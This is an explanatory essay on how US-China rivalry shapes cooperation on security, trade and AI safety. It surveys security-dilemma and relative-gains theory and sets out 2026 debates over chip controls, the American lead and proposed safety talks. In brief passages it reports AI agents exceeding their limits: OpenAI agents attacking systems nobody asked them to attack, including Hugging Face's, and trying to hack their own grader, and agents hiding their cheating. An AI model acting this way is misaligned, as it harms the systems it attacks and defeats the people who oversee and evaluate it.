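# How Rivalry Between China and the United States Affects Their Cooperation on Security, Trade and AI

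## Background: the rivalry and the kinds of cooperation at stake

China and the United States have the two largest economies in the world, the two largest military budgets and most of the leading AI developers. Each government treats the other as its main competitor and judges most issues, from port contracts to student visas, partly by how they affect that competition. Scholars call a lasting competition of this kind a strategic rivalry. The two countries still trade on a huge scale, hold summits, work together against drug smuggling and have opened official talks about the dangers of AI. Scholars of international relations have long asked how far rival states can cooperate in these ways. AI is a new and awkward case because both governments want to make the technology safer but also hope to use it to get ahead of each other.

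### From engagement to declared competition

The United States and China opened full diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. For most of the next four decades, American governments followed a policy they called engagement. They encouraged trade, investment and university exchanges, partly for profit and partly in the hope that a richer China would be easier to get along with. The two countries quarrelled throughout over human rights, spying and, above all, Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms. But neither made competition the declared purpose of its policy towards the other.

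That changed in 2017. In July China published a national AI plan to catch up by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. Under President Donald Trump, great-power competition became the organising principle of US foreign policy, according to *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a paper that the think tank Brookings published during his first term. The United States then imposed tariffs, screened Chinese investment more tightly and brought more prosecutions for economic espionage. In 2022 the Biden administration added sweeping controls on exports of AI chips.

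The leaders' meetings of 2026 softened the tone. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The results of the first two meetings included a US$30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, and a trade truce that runs to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi describes the label for the new phase, a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", as the joint work of both leaders. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for this relationship, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Arms-control specialists use "strategic stability" to mean a nuclear balance in which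 neither side gains by striking first. The leaders use the term far more loosely. Xi spoke of respect, fairness and reciprocity, and in the same meeting warned the United States over Taiwan.

### High and low politics

High politics covers the matters that a state treats as bearing on its survival and power, chiefly war, nuclear weapons, alliances and strategic technology. Low politics covers routine economic and social affairs, such as farm trade or tourism. The distinction owes much to *Obstinate or Obsolete* (Hoffmann, 1966), an essay on why the countries of Western Europe had begun to merge their markets but not their foreign policies or their defence. Optimists at the time expected integration to spread from one sector to the next until governments were bound together, largely without planning it. Hoffmann thought this could work only where governments could tolerate an occasional loss.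 A country that loses from a common policy on coal may gain from one on wheat, and it stays in as long as it gains overall. On a vital issue, gains elsewhere do not make up for a loss and "nobody wants to be fooled," so governments prefer to rely on themselves, even when that is also risky.

Hoffmann's essay is better evidence about how deep cooperation can go than about whether it can happen at all. He was writing about integration, in which states hand authority to a common body. If allies such as France and West Germany would not pool their defence, China and the United States certainly will not. But a hotline or a limit on some weapon requires much less than integration does.

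The Shenzhen meeting fits the pattern fairly well. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed there, thought farm trade was easier to advance than AI or semiconductor export controls. According to Xinhua, Xi listed as successes counternarcotics, the return of illegal immigrants and the fight against telephone and online fraud.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two American political scientists, objected in the 1970s that issues have no fixed ranking. Where companies, banks and ministries connect two countries through many channels and force is of little use between them, issues such as currencies or oil prices can take priority over military matters. On this view, governments do much to shift the line between high and low politics.

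AI chips show how an economic issue can become a security issue. Graphics processors were first made for video games. They do many simple calculations at once, and researchers found that this also suited them to training neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Armies and intelligence agencies then took an interest in these networks. Selling the processors to China could now add to a rival's military power, so Washington began to decide which chips could go. Technologies with both civilian and military uses are called dual use. Hoffmann had allowed that when governments disagree badly enough about vital matters, the disagreement can spread to economic ones.

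### The security dilemma and trust

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. No world government protects states from one another, so each arms itself. Its neighbours cannot be sure why it is arming, so they feel less safe and arm in turn. The first state ends up no safer than it was, and this can happen even if no state wants a war.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, noted that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, while a state's defenses can threaten other states. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade. Brookings predicted the same problem between the United States and China as they add AI to their weapons. Each government might seek an edge by taking more control of its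 own research and revealing less of it, giving the other more reason to worry.

How severe the security dilemma becomes depends on technology. Jervis argued that it eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when others can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. AI makes the second condition hard to meet. A system that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or intruders exploit them, so knowing only that a rival has such a system reveals little about how the rival intends to use it.

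Jervis explained the problem of trust with Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay goes after the rabbit. Trust here is the probability a hunter assigns to the others staying. Between states, it is the probability one side assigns to the other preferring to keep an agreement rather than exploit it.

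The worse it is to wait alone, the more a hunter must trust the other to stay, as an example with invented numbers shows. For each of two hunters, sharing the stag is worth 4, catching a rabbit while the other waits is worth 3, a rabbit each is worth 2, and waiting alone is worth 1. A hunter who believes with probability *p* that the other will stay can expect 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from staying and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from leaving, so staying is better if *p* is above one half. If the hunter who waits alone will starve, an outcome valued at −8, staying is better only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent, even though the hunters like stag as much as before.

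This arithmetic underlies one of Jervis's main claims, that states find it easier to trust when they can survive being cheated. The American dispute over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb centred on whether the United States could. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates believed such a lead would mean near-certain catastrophe.

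Cooperation is harder in a second game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does best by cheating while the other keeps its word, so in a single round both cheat, however much they trust each other. Cooperation becomes possible if the game goes on indefinitely, since a player who cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Much of the debate about China and the United States is about which of these games they are playing.

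Unlike Rousseau's hunters, states also change leaders, who cannot bind their successors, so even a government that believes its counterpart today has to wonder about the next one. Ng reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", an assurance that covers only the time both men are in power.

### Relative gains

Two governments may fail to agree on a deal that each expects the other to keep, because one of them would gain more. Joseph Grieco made this argument in 1988 on behalf of realism, the school which holds that states must rely on their own power because no authority stands above them. A partner that gains more from a deal could later use its added strength against the other state. Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is the partner's gain and *k* is the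 weight the state puts on the gap between them. Suppose the United States would gain 3 from a chip sale and China would gain 5. If *k* is 1, the sale has a value of 1 to the United States, which allows it. If *k* is 2, the value is −1, and the United States blocks the sale even though it would make both countries richer.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) argued that the size of *k* depends on the constraints states face, and that theorists had been wrong to treat concern about relative gains as a fixed preference. A rival's extra gain is alarming if the rival could use it to attack and win, but much less so if a war would ruin both states. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) argued that this concern obstructs cooperation between two states but has less effect when there are more, because a state that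 turns down a profitable deal with one competitor falls behind all the others that accept theirs.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) then debated the issue in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case, and that Powell had left out other reasons for a state to care whether another gains more. Snidal replied with an additional proof that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows, whether or not one accepts the assumptions Grieco disputed.

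Snidal's result is usually a point against the realists, but it gives little reason for optimism about advanced AI, which is much closer to the two-player case than a market like soybeans, with its many buyers and sellers. During Trump's first term, Brookings estimated that about half of the world's roughly 4,500 AI companies were in the United States and a third were in China. But Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less where the situation was not a Prisoner's Dilemma to begin with. If an AI disaster would hurt both countries so badly that neither would gain by cheating on a safety measure, it may not matter much which country benefits more from the measure.

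### Tools for governments that distrust each other

A confidence-building measure is a modest step that lowers the risk of two countries misreading each other's actions, without limiting either side's forces. In 2014, for example, the United States and China agreed to notify each other of major military activities and to follow common rules when their ships and aircraft meet. Such measures need little trust, so governments can start with them, but they are also easy to abandon, and Beijing has suspended military talks when relations worsened.

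Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, and a 2015 US-China agreement shows what can happen when there is little of it. President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets. The agreement provided for no inspections, so each government had to rely on what its own intelligence services and private security firms could find. Within a few years, a Brookings paper noted, reports suggested that China had resumed this hacking. Given the ill will this caused in Washington, the paper suggested that separate talks on interference in each other's politics might have to begin unofficially, on Track 2.

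Track 1 means official talks between governments, such as those of the US-China Board of Trade, whose officials first met by video on 13 November 2026. Track 2 means unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and companies, who can suggest ideas without committing anyone. The Chinese search company Baidu opened a Track 2 channel when it joined the Partnership on AI, a US-based group in which companies discuss good practice.

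### What AI security cooperation is meant to prevent

AI security cooperation means joint or parallel steps by governments to reduce dangers from AI to national or global security. One danger is a military accident. Brookings described a hypothetical confrontation in the South China Sea in which robotic and AI-guided forces escalate before anyone has settled how humans will keep control of decisions. Another is deliberate misuse. A terrorist group could use an AI system to help design a pathogen, or a criminal gang could use one to break into hospital networks. A third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. Xi touched on this last danger in Shenzhen when he called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua.

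In a military accident, each country's forces are part of the danger to the other. A terrorist or an uncontrollable AI system could threaten both countries, though the knowledge needed to stop either may also be valuable to a rival.

### The disagreement

People who accept these concepts still disagree about how rivalry affects cooperation. Some think rivalry rules out serious cooperation on AI, because a side that kept its promises would risk giving the other the lead. Others think it only limits cooperation, and that hotlines and warnings remain possible where binding restrictions do not. A third argument is that rivalry makes cooperation more urgent, because competitors in a hurry cut corners and misread each other.

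They also disagree about whether trust or agreements should come first. Some hold that trust must come first, and that an agreement between governments that do not respect each other will fail at its first test. Others hold that trust grows as agreements are kept. Chen took this second view in Shenzhen, advising that cooperation begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, and that the results be used to build mutual trust. The Stag Hunt suggests another possible approach, which is to reduce the harm from being cheated so that a government can sign with only moderate trust in the other side. Whether this is feasible for AI depends on how quickly each country could detect a broken promise and how much advantage it would have lost by then.

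## The view that the United States should secure its lead first

Some people think the United States should build a wide lead in AI before asking China for restraint, so that a broken promise would do little harm. Most of them accept that AI could endanger both countries, and many want serious talks with Beijing one day.

### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that AI may decide the balance of power. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and chain together software flaws without human help. The company argued that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. Anthropic expected later models to matter more, because they would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and AI itself,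 and because a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks.

The strength of this claim depends on how far AI advances. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, would transform geopolitics and could arrive within three to five years, but that it "is not a given". In January 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued that chip policy should depend on whether superintelligence is within reach. If it is, they argued, a rival could not quickly imitate it, and the United States should tighten export controls "to the limits of enforceability". The other half of the reasoning is in the title of the Brookings commentary where their argument appears, *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*.

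Supporters of this view also argue that Washington cannot rely on a Chinese promise to hold back. McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China under Biden and on arms control with Russia in Trump's first term, made this case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He granted that a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten both countries, but argued that the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists. He therefore thought it very unlikely to sign anything that would stop it catching up. Even if it did sign, he argued, Washington could not check its compliance, and he considered China's record on arms-control promises poor.

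McGuire also thinks Beijing uses talks on AI safety to gain access to American technology. His main evidence is the only official meeting on AI between the two governments during the Biden years, held in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts to describe the gravest shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He connects this with the writings of leading Chinese military strategists, who call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. These strategists also think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

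One meeting is weak evidence of a settled method. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blamed the trouble in Geneva on a mismatch between the two delegations, which better planning could fix. China also had an obvious reason to complain about the chip controls, whatever it thought about safety, because its AI companies call the controls their biggest constraint.

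Anyone who accepts these claims will conclude that safety depends on an American lead. A country far ahead can negotiate from a stronger position, or it has room to slow down and take care. People who hold this view disagree about which of these purposes the lead should serve, and some want it for other reasons.

### Winning without new limits

President Trump put the position most simply when he told reporters in Ireland in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Later that month he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg,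 2026) reported both statements. He seems to have meant that Department of Justice prosecutors enforcing existing law are protection enough. His executive order of January 2025, issued in the first days of his second term, had already made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*.

On this view, the country that leads in AI handicaps itself if it accepts limits. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) defended Trump's instinct by describing two ways to win. A country can produce the open-weight model that everybody else builds on, which anyone may download and modify, or it can reach superintelligence first. Leavy thinks that inspections and tests before release would hinder both, and that China is already ahead in open-weight models. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight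 model, three billion times in six months.

Trump's position leaves more room for contact with China than his slogans suggest. In the week of the September summit, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, which would not limit either country's models. Trump also said China shared his wish to leave AI alone. Xi's call at the same summit for AI to stay under human control suggested some openness to setting boundaries, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

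This version does little to address the risk of losing control of AI. A lead over China does not protect Americans from an American system that escapes its developers' control, and prosecutors mostly act after harm has occurred.

### Tighter controls first, safety terms later

McGuire sees three ways Beijing might come to negotiate in good faith. Washington could loosen its chip controls, let China catch up and hope that good-faith talks follow. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds in China. Or it could apply what he calls "maximum pressure" by closing every gap in the controls so that the American lead grows. He prefers maximum pressure, alongside talks that cover safety but not the chip controls.

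The plan depends on each step leading to the next. Chinese developers still rely on American computing power, which they buy, rent abroad or smuggle in, and on American tools for making chips at home. McGuire estimates that if Washington cut off both, the American lead would grow from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Beijing would then see American AI as a profound risk to its security and accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States. It would keep the agreement because it would expect superior American models to help detect and punish cheating. Washington would need less trust to sign because it could survive being cheated.

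Support for the controls crosses party lines. In Senate testimony titled *AI and the American Dream*, the former Trump official Feith (2026) called them important to preserving American advantages over China. But McGuire gave no calculation for his figure of eighteen to twenty-four months, and his own history of arms control gives reason to doubt the plan. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons, he wrote, until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and nine months later they had a hotline and a partial test ban. The United States had been well ahead in nuclear weapons throughout the years of failure, so if he is right about the crisis, shared fear rather than American superiority led to the agreements.

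MacCarthy and Schonander object to bargaining itself. They want each government to share its methods of testing and securing models, and to adopt whatever it finds useful without waiting for the other to do the same. They agree with McGuire that the talks should leave chip controls alone, and quote him saying that even tighter controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

### Victory over the Chinese system

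Gallagher and Pottinger (2024), in *No Substitute for Victory*, wanted the United States to seek much more than a lead in one technology. Mike Gallagher then chaired the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They credited Biden with strengthening alliances in Asia and restricting China's access to American technology, but accused his administration of squandering these gains for a short-term thaw in relations with China. They argued that "managing competition" risks putting process above results and leads to diplomatic initiatives that "generate only complacency".

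Gallagher and Pottinger argued that Beijing was not aiming for a stalemate, citing its support for Russia, Iran and North Korea and a nuclear arsenal that had more than doubled since 2020. They concluded that the United States should not aim for one either. On the podcast School of War, they discussed their programme to rebuild American military power, reduce China's economic leverage and recruit a broader coalition against it.

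Rush Doshi, who had recently worked in the Biden White House, criticised the article. Pottinger and Gallagher replied in *What Does America Want from China?* that Doshi's assessment of the Chinese threat had much in common with their own. The dispute was mainly about how the competition should end, which matters a good deal for AI. McGuire wants a lead so that the two governments can eventually reach an agreement. If the aim is instead to defeat the Chinese system, an agreement is useful only as far as it helps to do that, and it does harm if it makes Americans relax. Chinese leaders can read these arguments in *Foreign Affairs*, and a government that expects its rival to seek its defeat has little reason to open its most valuable computers to inspection.

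### Slowing down while staying ahead

Some of the strongest supporters of chip controls build AI and warn that it could cause a catastrophe. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared sales of advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on developers to slow down.

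Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, having companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

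Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's rule that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, above all China's. If American labs are nine months ahead and Chinese labs keep up their speed, the Americans can delay for nine months before the two are level. That is too short for Amodei, who thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's policy paper estimated that the United States could reach a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a better one. A lead of that length would allow a longer slowdown.

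The savings might last a little longer than this calculation implies. If Chinese labs depend on distilling American models as heavily as Anthropic believes, slower progress on frontier models in the United States would give them less to copy.

The more serious difficulty is that the United States cannot use the same part of its lead both to bargain with China and to slow down for safety work. McGuire needs a wide and growing gap to get Beijing to negotiate, while Amodei would let the gap shrink to make time for safety work. If a slowdown used up the whole lead, the United States might have safer models, but it would have no lead left to bargain with. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) proposes to solve this by having Washington secure Chinese restraint in return for slowing down. The United States would then be relying on a Chinese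 promise while the lead that was supposed to back it up was shrinking.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. For the international part of his plan, he again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

Shultz accuses him of implying, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI, and of crediting American companies with more care than they have shown. The second charge is hard to rebut, since the agents that went out of control were American. On the first charge, Anthropic had offered some evidence in May. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and in a US government test a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common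 trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But that test measured resistance to misuse, so it is weak evidence about loss of control. Anthropic also acknowledged that a growing number of Chinese researchers were worried about AI risks. It competes with Chinese labs, so the controls it recommends would also help its business.

### Would a bid for dominance provoke China?

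An American lead large enough to make Americans feel safe might convince Chinese leaders that they are about to lose. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises this objection against Amodei, drawing on a report that FP Analytics published in March 2025. According to the report, if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became lasting. Bauschard describes the lead, from Beijing's perspective, as a "closing window". In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress publicly recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence before China.

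Supporters of this view usually reply that China is racing anyway. Anthropic pointed out that Beijing began its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the American chip controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who led the American team in Geneva, tells critics of the controls that if China had the chips as well as the talent and the energy, "we'd be in a much tighter race today."

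This reply is convincing about the race, since China would be building advanced AI whatever the United States did. It is much less convincing about sabotage, because a country that is close behind has less reason to attack the leader than one that is about to lose for good. The objection applies most strongly to McGuire's plan, which works by alarming Beijing. He expects the alarm to produce concessions, but it could instead lead China to blockade Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Anthropic answers that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. It might once it existed, but the danger is greatest before then, while China could still gain something by acting.

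### How large the lead is

Recent estimates put American models less than a year ahead. In the spring of 2026, McGuire estimated the lead at eight months. Dan Wang, writing on 12 November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at six to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put it at nine months by the end of that month, up from a previous three to six. A single figure leaves out much of the comparison. Bauschard points out that one country can have the best model while the other has more AI at work in its factories, and that a militarily useful lead also requires drones, minerals and engineers.

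The gap in computing capacity is much wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI. They used satellite images of the cooling units to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that Horinger had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects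 that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Wang estimates that the United States as a whole has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. The gap in chip production is even larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the specialised memory that AI chips need, its output in 2028 would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. The United States could narrow the gap much faster by allowing chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that sales of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

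A sevenfold advantage in computing has given the United States a lead of well under a year in models. Anthropic attributes the small lead to leaks: smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and distillation. Others think the export controls themselves have failed. A writer for Lawfare noted that the gap in models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and suggested that trying to deny China the technology may have sped this up. Sebastian Mallaby supported the controls in 2023 because he thought they would create a big American lead, but he told The Wire China that he later came to argue they had failed.

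The current lead would allow a short slowdown, but by McGuire's own estimate it is too small to change Beijing's mind. According to Parekh, Washington and the American AI companies moved in November 2026 to block smuggling, foreign rental and distillation at the same time. If China stayed close because of these leaks, the lead should grow well past nine months during 2027. If it is still under a year by the end of 2027, the case for delaying serious negotiation until the lead is large enough will be much weaker.

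## The view that rivals should cooperate on shared dangers now

Other people think the two governments should start working together on AI safety now, however wide the American lead is, because some of the dangers would hurt both countries. They think a shared interest in avoiding disaster is enough to begin with, even while the countries remain rivals. They disagree, sometimes sharply, about how much to ask for. Some want only an exchange of technical advice, while others want a treaty that would stop both countries from building superintelligence.

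### What both countries have to fear

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, adds a possible market crash caused by automated trading to the dangers of terrorism, military accident and loss of control. Trade would also spread damage from one country to the other. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* repeats a warning that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would affect the whole world about as badly as the COVID pandemic did.

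The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is a small example of a danger that has little to do with which country leads in AI. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. According to Roytburg, the team then fought off the attack with an open Chinese model.

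Supporters of early cooperation often cite the Cold War. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that Washington and Moscow worked together to prevent accidental nuclear war, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and limit chemical and biological ones. But Werbach also points out that many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value. Each government would fear an AI system that finds unknown software flaws if terrorists had it, but would find the same system useful itself, so neither is likely to give it up. The two governments therefore have less to agree on than the list of shared dangers suggests.

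Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, dispute the view that the United States should secure its lead in AI before cooperating with China. They argue that China has enough skilled engineers to build very powerful AI and that Washington cannot keep computing power from it for ever. Each increase in computing power also brings a smaller improvement than the one before, so a leader cannot count on scale to stay far ahead. If they are right, export controls only delay China's development of dangerous systems, and a model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous if it arrives nine months after its American equivalent.

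### Exchange without bargaining

The least ambitious proposal requires no promises from either government. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls it "AI safety in parallel". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, expects each government to keep advancing the technology and to make it safer in its own interest, whatever the other does. The most important decisions will then happen inside each country, though talks can give each side better methods and a clearer idea of what the other is doing.

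The methods Sheehan has in mind are mainly tests for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or escaping an operator's control. Sharing them carries some risk, because learning how to test for an ability can come close to learning how to build it. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. He also thinks Americans could learn from Chinese regulators, who have several years' experience of making companies register and test their models.

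Information about the other side could also slow the race a little, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume there are none and may cut their own. Sheehan thinks people who discuss a risk in detail can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about it, so American officials would not have to take Chinese officials at their word. These discussions build confidence that the other side understands the risk. That confidence falls short of trust, because a government can understand a danger well and still take the risk.

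MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's framework and say the talks should cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable models that could damage vital infrastructure. The talks should leave out chip controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict its open-weight models. Almost all Chinese models are open, so Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. Chinese access to American models is just as sensitive in Washington. Anthropic's programme for repairing software with Claude Mythos grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use the model.

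These exclusions would make the talks easier to hold, but they would also limit what the talks could achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge that nobody knows how to keep open-weight models secure once users can modify them out of the developer's sight. They want experts from both countries to work on the problem together. If the experts fail, the remaining safeguard is to keep the most dangerous models unpublished, but under the proposed agenda neither country could demand that.

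### Crisis management and red lines

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants the governments to agree on more. He proposes a "crisis management mechanism" for setting red lines, which are acts that both governments agree in advance are unacceptable. His list covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and the use of AI by third parties such as terrorists.

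If AI agents from an American company broke into the control systems of a Chinese port, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether Washington had ordered the attack. A hotline would let Washington explain, but the explanation would be easier to believe if the two governments had already agreed what counts as an incident, who calls whom and what evidence to provide. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two governments agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other and review incidents together. The proposal borrows its format from the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea.

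MacCarthy and Schonander think Triolo expects too much of the next round of talks, because a red line, unlike a hotline, restricts what both sides may do. Some of his red lines would be much easier to agree on than others. Neither government wants terrorists to have pathogens, but a rule against stealing models would mostly restrict China, whose labs are behind, and a rule on cyber operations would limit abilities that both countries want to keep.

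### Sustained senior diplomacy

Sullivan wants senior officials to meet regularly, even if the results are modest at first. He values unofficial Track 2 talks but thinks they cannot replace direct contact between governments. He sees no conflict between such diplomacy and competition. He says he worked hard in office to keep the American lead, and he thinks intense competition makes diplomacy more necessary.

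Sullivan's main evidence is the joint statement of November 2024, in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. He writes that hardly any reasonable person would disagree, yet the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to be suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so Beijing distanced itself somewhat from Moscow by agreeing with Washington.

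The statement is good evidence that the two governments can agree on something about military AI while they compete. Sullivan considers it a foundation for further agreements. MacCarthy and Schonander also like it, but because neither government made its policy depend on the other's, which left only the timing and setting of the announcement to negotiate. If they are right, Sullivan's best example shows that the two sides can announce a restraint each already wanted, but it is much weaker evidence that either would accept one it did not want.

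Singer (2026), who also works at Carnegie, argued before the Beijing summit in May that the two countries have to lay the foundation for any global conversation on AI. He admitted there would never be a good time for this diplomacy, but thought 2026 was much better than 2024.

### Binding, verified limits

The most ambitious proposals would restrict what the two countries may build. Some come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, called for red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself,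 or deceive its developers about any of this. The scientists could not enforce these rules. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered their answers to hide their cheating.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the training of any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor training runs above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. These terms are severe, since developers had passed the 10²⁴ limit years earlier. The institute accepted that governments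 did not yet have the will to sign.

Amodei would begin with much easier, narrow agreements that every country could support, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He proposed this by video to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, at what *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to Roytburg, governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he also wanted common standards for testing models.

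Biological weapons are a sensible place to start, because an epidemic would not stop at a border and neither government gains if terrorists can cause one. But the ban would add little to existing law, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids such weapons, however they are designed, and both countries belong to it. The verification would be new, but it is much harder to agree on.

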